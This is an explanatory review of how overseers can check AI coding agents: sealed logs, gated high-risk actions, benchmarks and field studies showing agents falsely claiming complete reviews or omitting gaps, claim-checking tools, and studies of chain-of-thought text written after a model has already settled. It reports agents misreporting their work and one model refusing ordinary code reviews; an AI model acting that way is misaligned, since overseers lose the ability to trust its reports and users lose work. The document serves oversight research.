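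A Merkle root covers every entry in a batch, including the last. When Bindschaedler and colleagues added Merkle trees, their system detected the edits and deletions of the final event that the chain had missed. Only anchoring exposed the forks, and it exposed all ten. An operator who controls the tree can rebuild it as easily as a chain, so the root needs an anchor too.

### What a sealed log proves

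When a log matches its anchor, a verifier knows that every entry existed, in its current order, when the anchor was made, and that nobody has since changed, removed or inserted one. She doesn't have to trust the operator for any of this. But as Ojewale and colleagues note, a verified sequence doesn't show that one event caused the next.

A matching hash also doesn't show that an entry was true when somebody wrote it. In the invented case, the agent's false claim that it reviewed all 40 files enters the log as entry 3. Anyone with the log and the anchor could later use the chain to confirm that the entry hasn't changed, but this check wouldn't reveal that the claim is false.

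Preserving a false sentence is still useful. If the same log holds the harness's entries for the 31 files, it also preserves the contradiction. The agent can't change 40 to 31 when the engineer asks questions, and a vendor can't deny that its agent made the claim.

A seal protects only the entries that exist, so showing that a record is complete requires separate evidence. Zhao and colleagues explain that auditing standards already distinguish between whether recorded events happened and whether every event was recorded. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their system's goals. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because the recorder numbers only what it receives.

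*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a system for groups of agents and robots in which every agent signs its messages and cites the hashes of the messages it is acting on. If somebody deletes a message, later citations to it point to nothing, and the system flags the gap. This works only if the agents influence each other solely through recorded messages and nobody steals a signing key. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, as future work, running the recorder on hardware that can prove which program it is executing. An outsider could then check that the operator hadn't replaced the recorder with one that skips entries.

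A simpler option is to have a different writer keep a second record. In the teaching case by Zhao and colleagues, the agent logs that it sent an email under a particular permission. The authorisation server recorded a person approving that permission at 10:02:11, and the mail gateway recorded the delivery at 10:02:15, along with an attachment hash that matches the approved one. Together, the three records are good evidence about this one email.

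Even a complete and unaltered record can't always show whether the work was good. Du and Chen consider rules for judging an agent only by the messages it received and produced. They prove that if agents can make honest mistakes, no such rule can both clear every agent that did its duty and catch every agent whose wrong output caused harm. If the billing agent opened all 40 files but overlooked a fault, its record could look the same as the record of a successful review, and somebody would have to examine the code again to find out whether anything was missed.

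### Corrections and deletions

Nobody can edit a sealed log, so corrections have to go in as new entries. If the billing agent noticed an hour later that it had missed nine files, it would have to append a correction that refers to its earlier report. This gives the overseer better evidence than a silent edit would, because she can see the mistake, the correction and the time between them. But anyone who reads only the first entry will still read a false claim, so software that displays the log should show the two together.

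Private information is a harder problem, because agents' logs contain a lot of it. Khan and K S found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 of 102,233 raw records, spread over 16 of the 45 sessions. Only 44 of those records were prompts from people. The rest were 654 messages and 628 tool calls in which the agents repeated the strings. Sealing such a log would leave the strings in it permanently. Logs can also contain personal data that the firm must later erase by law, but removing an entry from a chain breaks every later link.

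Khan and K S filter out sensitive content before it reaches the log. Their filter discards messages, reasoning, commands and tool output, and replaces anything left that looks like a credential. The sealed log contained none of the strings, but an overseer can't use it to study the agent's stated reasons.

Other designs put only a hash of the sensitive content in the chain and store the content elsewhere in encrypted form. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a system in which the operator can erase the encrypted content and leave the row in place. The chain still verifies because it was calculated from the hash. The system marks the row as redacted and adds an entry about the redaction. The record still shows that the agent requested an action at that point and what the system decided, but not the content.

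Operators can also erase content by destroying the key that decrypts it. The system by Bindschaedler and colleagues derives each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so deleting an event's key achieves nothing while the batch key exists, because anyone with the batch key can recalculate it. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys satisfies European data protection law, since that depends partly on what the remaining metadata reveals. A bare hash can also reveal the erased content. If the content was a phone number, somebody could hash every possible number until one matched. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this, provided the operator destroys that value as well.

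An overseer who wants a permanent record of the agent's reasons has to plan for it. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the chain of thought out of the record because it varies between models and raises privacy concerns, and because contracts may forbid logging it. The overseer could store the reasoning separately and seal its hash. If she kept the text, she could later use the hash to prove that it hadn't changed.

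### Checking the action instead of the account

In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) proposes a rival design that restricts what an agent can do and leaves its reasoning alone. The proposal draws on how institutions treat doctors, judges and financial officers. Nobody monitors a doctor's thoughts, but a prescription for a controlled drug requires a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid registration, each from a separate authority. Similarly, an agent could plan and reason freely but have no power to carry out certain high-risk actions by itself.

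Suppose the billing agent wants to release a new version of the software:

1. It declares this intention to a control program called the hub. The hub returns a random identifier for the request and a list of the evidence it needs.
2. The agent asks separate services for the evidence. A testing service, a code review system and a security scanner each check their own facts and return a signed statement that includes the identifier and an expiry time.
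3. The hub verifies the signatures, the identifier and the expiry times, and makes sure that no statement is missing. It then applies a fixed rule. In Salfeld-Nebgen's example, the tests must pass and cover at least 80% of the code, and the change needs at least two approvals, no unresolved comments and no serious vulnerabilities.
4. If every condition holds, the hub releases the software or gives the agent a permission that covers only this action. Otherwise it refuses. Either way, it adds the decision to a tamper-evident log.

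The agent delivers the evidence but can't forge it, because it doesn't have the services' signing keys. It can't reuse last week's test result either, because that result has a different identifier.

The main benefit is that the decision no longer depends on whether the agent's reasons are honest. The false sentence about 40 files would never reach the hub. The hub can also use facts missing from the agent's records, such as whether a licence is still valid. It checks these facts before an irreversible action instead of documenting the action afterwards.

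A record that the agent doesn't write alone also helps with approvals. For another email in the case by Zhao and colleagues, the agent's log contains a user's confirmation from the chat window, but the authorisation server has no permission that covers the message. Someone reading only the agent's log might think the user had properly authorised the email. A hub that required the server's permission would have blocked it.

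Salfeld-Nebgen offers a proof of concept and worked examples, but no experiment. Kodathala tested a simpler gate, which checks who is asking and what the rules allow before a tool runs. The models that completed all eight attack scenarios refused between 38% and 100% of them, but the gate blocked every dangerous call they made. As Kodathala says, a rule that forbids a tool will obviously block that tool, but the result matters because it was the same for every model. In a banking test, the gate also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, and the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed fell from 100% to 80%.

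In exchange, the overseer gives up checking the agent's purpose. An agent can request a permitted action for a bad reason, or divide a harmful plan into steps that each pass. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges this and compares it to a doctor writing a formally correct prescription for an illegitimate purpose. The design also relies on the services that supply the evidence. A signature shows that the testing service reported a pass, but the service may be wrong or compromised, and the facts may change between the check and the action. The hub covers only actions that someone has designated as high-risk. Collecting several statements also takes time, so the method is poorly suited to frequent routine work.

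The method works best where an outside service can establish the facts that matter. For a software release, much of the evidence already exists in separate systems. But Salfeld-Nebgen's rule also requires two approvals, and if people give them, the agent isn't releasing software alone. For the security review, a file server could confirm that the agent opened 40 files, but no service could confirm that it read them carefully. The engineer would have to check a sample of the files herself or look for evidence in what the agent wrote about them.

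## How often agents' reports match what they did

An engineer who can't redo all of an agent's work has to rely partly on what the agent reports. Researchers have compared such reports with records of what the agents did, in staged tasks and in logs of real software development, and found that misleading reports were common in both.

### OverclaimBench

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench to measure how accurately agents describe the extent of their reviews. It has five tasks: a security audit of a billing service, a review of infrastructure settings, a decision on whether to release a payments service, a check of 240 mathematical proofs, and a plan based on a software team's backlog. Each task involves a collection of 100 to 519 files. Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, leaving 1,140 runs.

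All the tasks were feasible. Every collection fitted into every proprietary model's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The prompts didn't encourage the agents to hide anything, and included a request for each agent to say how it had scoped its review, so an agent that had skipped files had an obvious place to mention it.

To measure coverage, Smyth and colleagues identified every line that appears in only one file of a collection. They counted a file as touched if at least one of its unique lines appeared in the result of a tool call, including calls by subagents, which are agents that the main agent starts to do part of the work. Software can calculate this from the tool calls without any judgment. The measure is generous, because one line is enough to count a long file as touched.

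Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each agent's final message and saved report with the list of untouched files. An incomplete review counted as an explicit overclaim if the agent claimed to have read files it never touched, as an omission if the agent didn't mention the gap, and as an admission if the agent disclosed it.

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). In 409 of these runs (52.8%) they explicitly claimed a complete review, in 213 (27.5%) they didn't mention the gap, and in 152 (19.6%) they disclosed it. Smyth and colleagues call the first two kinds of report misleading, and together these account for 80.4% of the incomplete reviews. The table lists the models by how often they disclosed a gap. Its percentages are shares of each model's incomplete reviews.

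| Model | Incomplete reviews | Explicit overclaim | Omission | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64% | 19% | 17% |
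| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56% | 40% | 4% |

The misleading share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna, but the models misled in different ways. Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim of completeness, but it did not mention the gap in two-thirds of its incomplete reviews. Claude Opus 5 always either disclosed the gap or claimed there wasn't one. An overseer who looked only for false statements would rate Grok-4.6 the most honest of the twelve models, even though about three-quarters of its incomplete reviews were misleading.

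Some overclaims were extreme. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Omissions can be much subtler. GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. This was true, but compiling a file doesn't show the model its contents, and the agent had never opened 85 of the modules. No sentence in the report contradicts the record, so a check for false claims would miss the omission. An overseer can make such omissions easier to catch by requiring the agent to list every file it read, because software can compare the list with the log.

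To test the model that judged the reports, Smyth and colleagues had it judge each incomplete run eight times. All eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of these runs. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report was an overclaim or an omission, so the combined figure of 80.4% is more reliable than the separate figures for each.

The files also contained planted defects, such as a fraud alarm that somebody had switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file and 76.8% for agents that admitted a gap. Whether agents caught a defect depended mainly on what they had read, rather than on what they claimed. They reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had reached them, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. A false claim does harm after the review, because a reader who believes the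 review was complete has no reason to check the remaining files.

Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and spread the evidence across files, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the 67.9% is not a general rate of incomplete work. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. However, their lenient measure misses some shallow reading. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines, and none of these could count as an overclaim.

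### What happens when agents delegate

If agents skip files because the job is long, dividing it among subagents might help. Smyth and colleagues tested this with six Claude and GPT models in 1,200 further runs. Half the prompts required the agent to use subagents for substantial parts of the review, and the rest prohibited it.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
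| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegation clearly improved the work. It also reduced the total number of misleading reports from 276 to 183, because fewer reviews were incomplete. But when a gap remained, agents disclosed it even less often than without delegation. This may be because the main agent repeats its subagents' claims without checking them. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic has acknowledged Claude Opus 5 can do this, but their experiment didn't test whether it explains the result. Another possible reason is that the reviews still incomplete were unusual, since agents had completed many of the others by delegating.

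Agents that do better work therefore don't necessarily report it more accurately. A firm that switched to subagents would find more faults in its code, but it would still need to check each claim that the work is complete.

### Reports from real coding sessions

Staged tasks can't show how often agents misreport in ordinary use. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on 1,639 software projects. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions. A second pass discarded nearly half of the candidates as unsupported, leaving 16,118 episodes. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine.

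Agents misreported their own work in 22.58% of these episodes. The share was 20.36% in code editors and 26.66% on the command line, where developers tend to delegate larger jobs. In one example, a developer asked an agent to confirm that a task was complete and working. The agent said all 10 parts were in place. When the developer tried the feature, it failed because a database column was missing.

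The 22.58% is a share of the problems that developers complained about, so it doesn't show what proportion of reports are false. It leaves out cases where a developer believed a false report or fixed the code without complaining. Tang and colleagues also found that the share rose between February 2025 and April 2026, but the overall rate of problems fell over the same period, so false reports didn't necessarily become more frequent. The rise wasn't statistically significant within either editor sessions or command-line sessions, so the growing use of command-line agents may explain part of it.

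To estimate how often reports are false, researchers have to sample them whether or not anyone complained. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) did this in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions, and looked for one suitable report in each. They found none in 33 sessions, ruled 16 reports out of scope and couldn't decide whether another 16 were in scope, which left 435 reports.

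One researcher compared each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and a second verified the labels. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it clearly went beyond what the records established. They didn't call a claim unfaithful just because no test had been run. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

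"Unfaithful" is broader here than "overclaim". It includes wrong numbers, wrong technical explanations and fixes that don't work, as well as false statements about what the agent did. The 37.24% is therefore not directly comparable with the results from OverclaimBench.

Yang and colleagues studied the kinds of false claims agents make using a separate collection, drawn from the episodes that Tang and colleagues had labelled as misreporting. They kept cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent conceded that the claim was wrong or unsupported. They collected 395 claims this way and could classify 339 of them. The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to several categories.

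| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent reported that all changes were in place, but it had changed one form and left the page's other input fields as they were |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silence without any test that isolated it |
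| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent said its fix was part of a set of changes that had been merged an hour before the fix existed |

These shares cover only errors that users noticed and agents conceded. They probably understate errors that are hard to notice, such as a wrong explanation of a fix that works.

Dealing with a disputed claim took an average of 4.29 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent activity. The median time was 5.57 minutes, so a few long cases raise the average. These times exclude periods when the agent was waiting for the user, so they don't measure how long people spent on the problem. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% of messages sampled from other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction would have been with broken software, whatever the agent had said about it.

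### How real work can accompany a false report

Many of these agents had done real work. One agent in the study by Yang and colleagues had to update an outside contributor's proposed changes. It combined the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded the result to the main project instead of the contributor's copy, so the proposal hadn't changed. The tests showed that the code worked but couldn't detect that the agent had uploaded it to the wrong place.

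Another agent uploaded a fix to a live service and reported that the service was "deployed and healthy". A health check had passed, but it had tested the previous version, and the new one hadn't started yet. A third agent tried to fix a plugin that froze when the program started. The agent's test passed in 19 milliseconds, but the test used a stand-in for the program's real services. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it froze again on the next attempt.

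In each case, the evidence supported a narrower claim than the report made. A test supports a claim only about the version, place and conditions it covered. An overseer who sees real edits and passing tests in the log may reasonably become more confident in the whole report, even though none of those entries is relevant to the false sentence.

Agents may also not have checked the work they describe. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that coding agents ran a recognisable check after only 6.2% to 13.6% of editing rounds before editing again or finishing. An agent that reports success after so few checks may have no evidence of whether its work is correct.

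### Checking a claim against the record

A checker, whether a person or a program, first divides the report into separate claims and finds the entries that bear on each one. The difficulty then depends on the claim. The engineer's billing agent might make these four:

| Claim in the report | What the checker needs | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| "I reviewed all 40 files" | The log of files opened | Software counts them |
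| "All tests pass" | The test output and the version of the code tested | Software compares the two |
| "Refunds now work correctly" | Tests that cover the promised kinds of refund | A model or a person judges whether the tests are enough |
| "A rounding error caused the fault" | An experiment that separates this cause from others | Often impossible from the log alone |

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system that sorts claims in this way. It uses fixed rules wherever it can, for example to check whether the agent called a particular tool and with which inputs. It sends claims that need interpretation to a language model.

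*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) gives a detailed design for the mechanical part. When an agent calls a tool, the software that runs the tool creates a receipt that records the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results and selected facts, such as the sender of an email. The software signs the receipt with a key the model doesn't have. The model then writes its answer and labels each claim with its type and the receipt that supports it.

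How the software checks a claim depends on the type of claim. If the agent reports three emails from Alice, the software compares that number with the receipt. If the agent says it found no emails, the receipt must show an empty result. If the agent infers that Alice is worried, the software can confirm only that her emails exist, so it marks the claim as an inference. It adds a warning to any claim that has no receipt.

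Basu tested the system on 1,800 invented scenarios, of which 1,200 contained a planted error. It caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false statements that nothing was found. Each check took less than 15 milliseconds. The planted errors fit the types that the system checks for, so it would probably catch fewer of the errors in real reports. For example, it wouldn't detect the failed delivery described above, because the upload succeeded.

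### FaithDetector

Claims that need interpretation are harder to check, and a model that only reads the log may judge them poorly. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared customer-service agents' claims with the final state of a database. In airline and retail settings, agents falsely reported success on 45% to 48% of the tasks they failed. In a telecom setting where the simulated customer could also check the result, the figure was 3%. This suggests that independent checks discourage false claims, but Advani had only one such setting and doesn't claim to have shown the cause.

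Advani then asked five language models to judge whether agents had succeeded. He measured how often a judge gave a false success a higher suspicion score than a true one. Guessing would give 50%, and no judge exceeded 65%, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to believe agents that ended with confident language. These judges were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer ones may do better.

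FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built with GPT-6 Astra, checks individual claims instead of judging the task as a whole. It receives the complete report and the record of everything that happened before the report, but not any later complaint from the user, which would reveal that a claim was false. It looks for four categories of false claim by checking whether the report matches the observed results, whether the evidence belongs to the right object and version, how much of the task is complete, and whether the explanations have support. For each claim, it returns a verdict, the relevant excerpts and its reasons.

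The baseline used the same model and records, but its only instruction was to find unfaithful claims in the report. Yang and colleagues compared the two on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports.

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Unfaithful claims found (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |

F1 combines precision and recall into a single score that is high only if both are high. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims, so that the more numerous faithful claims do not dominate the result. The rates imply that the sample contained about 480 unfaithful claims. FaithDetector missed roughly 60 of them and wrongly flagged about 40 faithful claims, while the baseline missed nearly 200 unfaithful ones.

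One agent reported building a list with infinite scrolling, which loads more entries as the user moves down the page, but its code used a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the difference and the baseline didn't. In another case, an agent said that an installation command had created a certain file. The file hadn't existed before, the command had succeeded, and it normally creates that file. The researchers accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had looked for the file afterwards. Whether that is a false alarm depends on how much inference a checker should allow.

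### What these measurements leave unsettled

FaithDetector's score measures agreement with the researchers' labels, and the labels may be wrong. The second researcher checked the first one's work, which is a weaker safeguard than having two people label every report independently. Yang and colleagues also warn that their labels and FaithDetector may share errors. If both overlook the same kind of false claim, the score will be too high.

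The data from real work also come from a narrow group of developers. SWE-chat contains sessions from public projects whose developers chose to share their logs, and it may underrepresent work that developers abandoned. Tang and colleagues used SWE-chat as one of their two sources. Yang and colleagues took their disputed claims from Tang and colleagues' labels, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other. Neither study measures how often agents misreport inside private companies.

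Yang and colleagues couldn't classify 56 of the 395 disputed claims because the logs didn't establish the state of the work at the time. They also left unresolved claims out of FaithDetector's test, so its score applies only to claims that people could settle. When they calculated the 37.24%, they counted a report as having no unfaithful claim if its only doubtful claims were unresolved. The true share in their sample could therefore be higher, although a more lenient standard of evidence would lower it.

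### The cost of checking

Plain statements about actions are quick to check. Once a log exists, software needs only a fraction of a second to count the files an agent opened or confirm that it ran a command. The result is more reliable when a program independent of the agent intercepts and records its actions.

Checks that need judgment cost more but still seem affordable. Zhang and colleagues had a second model review coding agents' work and send back its findings so the agents could correct their work. The review and corrections together raised the average cost by 13% to 25% on one set of tasks and by at most 4% on another. They also raised the share of tasks solved by 3.9 to 9.5 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues measured whether the work was correct, not whether the report was true, so their figures are only a rough guide to the cost of checking reports. Yang and colleagues don't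 give a cost for FaithDetector.

Reviewers can also save time by concentrating on claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, the agents claimed that the work was complete in all nine unsupported final reports. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports in which they admitted partial completion or failure. *LEDGER* (2026) describes a tool that links each claim to the tool calls, files and checks behind it, so reviewers don't have to search the whole log.

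An overseer deciding how much autonomy to give an agent therefore doesn't need to take its claims about its actions on trust. She can require a list of reviewed files with every report and have software compare it with the log. She can use a model to check broader claims and personally examine those that would affect what gets merged. If nobody can settle a claim from the record, she can leave it out of the case for giving the agent more autonomy.

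She also doesn't have to find out why a report is false. Knowing the cause would help a developer correct the agent, and it might help predict what else the agent would misreport. But whatever the cause, the billing agent told her it had reviewed nine files it never opened, and she would have relied on the same kind of report if she had let it merge changes alone.

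## Whether reasons written before the act are better evidence than reasons given afterwards

The engineer can ask the billing agent for its reasons before each action or after the work is finished. The case for asking beforehand is strong in several respects, but part of it depends on an assumption about when a model makes its choice.

### The case for writing reasons down during the work

Vispute and Kadam base their case on the ambiguity in their database example, where identical tool calls followed from different reasons. They state the problem more generally by separating two kinds of information about step *k*:

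*S*ₖ = (*M*ₖ, *C*ₖ, *T*ₖ) and *R*ₖ = (*I*ₖ, *O*ₖ, *N*ₖ, *P*ₖ)

*S*ₖ is the stored state, which consists of the messages so far, the framework's saved values, and the tool calls. *R*ₖ is the reasoning, which consists of the agent's intent, what it concluded from the result, how that changed its strategy, and the version of the plan it was following. If the same *S* can occur with two different *R*s, no procedure that takes only *S* can return the right *R* in both cases.

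This argument is convincing for tool calls alone. It is weaker for a full record, because the model may have written its reason in the messages. Vispute and Kadam accept this, and argue only that extracting reasons from free text is error-prone and gives results too varied in form to compare across thousands of runs. That supports giving the agent a standard form more than it supports having the agent fill it in at a particular time. The form doesn't remove the ambiguity either, since different computations can produce the same sentence in the intent field.

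Early entries do preserve details that a later account might leave out. In the example, the agent first planned to check the network name, the listeners, the network and recent changes. The second check found a dead listener on one machine. The agent then wrote a new plan to investigate that machine, with a pointer to the step that prompted the change. A report written at the end could easily present the new plan as the original one.

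A reason written before the act can also be tested against the results. Suppose the billing agent writes that a rounding error affects refunds ending in half a cent, and that changing one line will correct only those refunds. If tests then show that every refund has changed, the results contradict the agent's explanation. An agent that explained itself afterwards could choose an explanation that fits the results. But a reason written in advance has this advantage only if it is specific, because a statement like "Checking the refund code for problems" is compatible with any outcome.

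The log must also show that the statement came first. Vispute and Kadam's example entries each contain both the intent and the tool's output, so an agent could fill in both after seeing the output. A stricter harness would store the intent as a separate entry before running the tool.

### What psychologists found about people's reasons

Doubts about reasons given afterwards predate language models. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked directly.

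Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices. Instead, they name plausible causes, and they are right when the real cause happens to be plausible. In several of the experiments, people who had only read a description of the situation named much the same causes as the participants.

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the reliability of people's reports of their own thinking depends on what they have to report and when. Someone who thinks aloud during a task reports information that is already in short-term memory. This may slow them down, but it generally doesn't change how they do the task. Someone who reports later has to retrieve the information from long-term memory, and may miss some of it or fill gaps by inference. Ericsson and Simon also argued that having to explain what they are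 doing, unlike just thinking aloud, can change how people do a task, because it makes them attend to information they would otherwise ignore.

This research supports early reports, but it supports logged reasons less than it may seem to. Instructing an agent to give a reason before opening each file is closer to asking for an explanation than to having it think aloud. Giving reasons early also can't reveal a cause the person never noticed. If the shoppers had given their reasons just before choosing, they probably still wouldn't have mentioned position.

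For language models, the comparison is only an analogy. Ericsson and Simon's account depends on how human memory works, and a model has no established counterpart to the short-term memory from which people report. An agent's earlier text stays in its input word for word unless the harness shortens it, so late reports needn't suffer from fading memory. The text also becomes input for the model's next step, so writing down a reason can influence the act. Nisbett and Wilson's warning applies better to models. Models learn from huge amounts of human writing, including people's explanations of what they did, so they can produce a plausible reason for almost any action, whatever caused it.

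### Designs that tie the reason to the act

Some designers require an agent to state a reason before it acts. Meng and colleagues do this for agents that do research by editing code and running experiments. The agent can freely try a change in a working copy, but the change enters the shared code only if the agent has formed a hypothesis that supports it, and every hypothesis must include a prediction. When the agent records an outcome, it must compare the measurement with that prediction, and the measurement must come from running the code, not from the agent's description of what happened.

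The approach was tried on three small projects: training a language model, speeding up a numerical simulation and designing a semiconductor device in simulation. In the second project, the agent made a change that sped up the simulation, but the mechanism it had given couldn't account for the gain. The log recorded both the improvement and the failed explanation, whereas a list of successful changes would have shown only the improvement. The failed explanation matters to anyone deciding whether the agent understands the code well enough to change it alone.

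The rule has a loophole, because the agent can inspect a change's effect before committing it. It could try ten changes, keep the one that worked, write a hypothesis to match and then commit. The logged hypothesis would come before the commit but after the result. To close the loophole, the harness would have to record every trial and reject any prediction made after the agent first saw the outcome. Meng and colleagues draw only modest conclusions from their trials and don't report how often predictions failed.

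*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a broader rule, under which an agent can make no lasting change, such as saving something to its long-term memory or approving a plan, without a record that carries a verdict. The records are "typed": each states what kind of claim the agent is making, which determines how the claim is tested. For example, a claim that two things occur together needs adequate data, while a claim that one causes the other needs evidence that can separate cause from coincidence.

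Chang and Chang illustrate this with the argument that schools should fund music lessons because children who take them do better at mathematics. The procedure splits it into three claims:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Children who take music lessons score higher | Provisionally accepted, if the data support it |
| Music lessons would raise scores | Deferred, because family income and other factors could explain the link |
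| Schools should therefore fund lessons | Rejected as stated, because it depends on the unproven causal claim |

Whoever defers a claim must name the missing evidence, such as a trial that assigns lessons at random. Any software that acts on the records must treat an incomplete or unreadable record as a refusal.

TRACE is a specification, and Chang and Chang leave its evaluation to future work. Its verdicts also concern whether the evidence supports a claim, not whether the agent acted because of that claim. An agent could choose a change for one reason and submit a record that justifies it with another. If the justification holds up, the engineer may be content with the change, but she would learn less about what the agent will do next time, because its next choice will depend on whatever actually drove this one.

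Both designs can ensure that a reason exists before a change takes effect, but the model may still have settled on the change before it produced the reason.

### Locating the moment of choice

Three studies from 2026 measured at what point in their chain of thought models settle on an answer. All three used questions with a known correct answer.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions. Some came from MMLU, a broad test that mainly requires recall, and others from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. At many points in each chain of thought, they tried to predict the model's eventual answer in three ways:

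- A probe, which is a small program trained to read the model's internal activations, predicted the answer from the activations up to that point.
- The researchers cut the text off and made the model answer immediately.
- A second language model read the text so far and reported which answer it indicated, if any.

If the probe can predict the answer long before the reader can, the model is writing as though the question were still open when its internal state already points to one option. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative. They measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the reader's accuracy changed as the text went on. A difference near 0 means the text reveals the answer at about the same rate as the model's internal state.

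| Model and questions | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The values compare slopes, so 0.417 doesn't mean that 41.7% of the text was performative. But the contrast between easy and hard questions is clear, especially for DeepSeek-R1. That model, when asked what "New World Order" meant, wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe's confidence in the final answer was above 90% from the start.

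A probe can be confident before the model has finished deciding. On a question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that was correct for an older version. The model then wrote about the version named in the question, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed. An overseer who dismissed everything after the first confident reading would have dismissed the reasoning that corrected the answer.

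Expressions of doubt were also somewhat informative. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence never fell below 90%. These responses had less than half as many reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracks per step as the others (0.020 compared with 0.045). But Boppana and colleagues found no consistent link between when a model expressed doubt and when its internal state shifted.

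### A sharp boundary in the text

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the single sentence at which a model settles. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence, made the model answer at once, and recorded its confidence *p*ᵢ in that answer. The boundary is the sentence that produces the largest increase:

*i*\* = the value of *i* that maximises *p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁

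Suppose a model's confidence is 0.20 before it writes anything, and 0.24, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.93 after each of its first four sentences. The largest increase, 0.66, comes at the second sentence, so that sentence is the boundary. For gpt-oss-20b, the model the paper examined most closely, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. This suggests the answer usually emerges abruptly.

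The boundary's position depended mainly on the model family. Across four sets of mathematics, logic and science problems, Google's Gemma 4 often reached it after 13% to 23% of its text, while gpt-oss-20b took 43% to 68%. The text after the boundary still contained many phrases that sounded like rechecking.

To test whether the later text mattered, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition mathematics problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the model kept its original answer in 95% of runs. When they cut the text at the boundary and altered 20% of the numbers before it, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they altered half the numbers instead, the figures were 72% and 27%.

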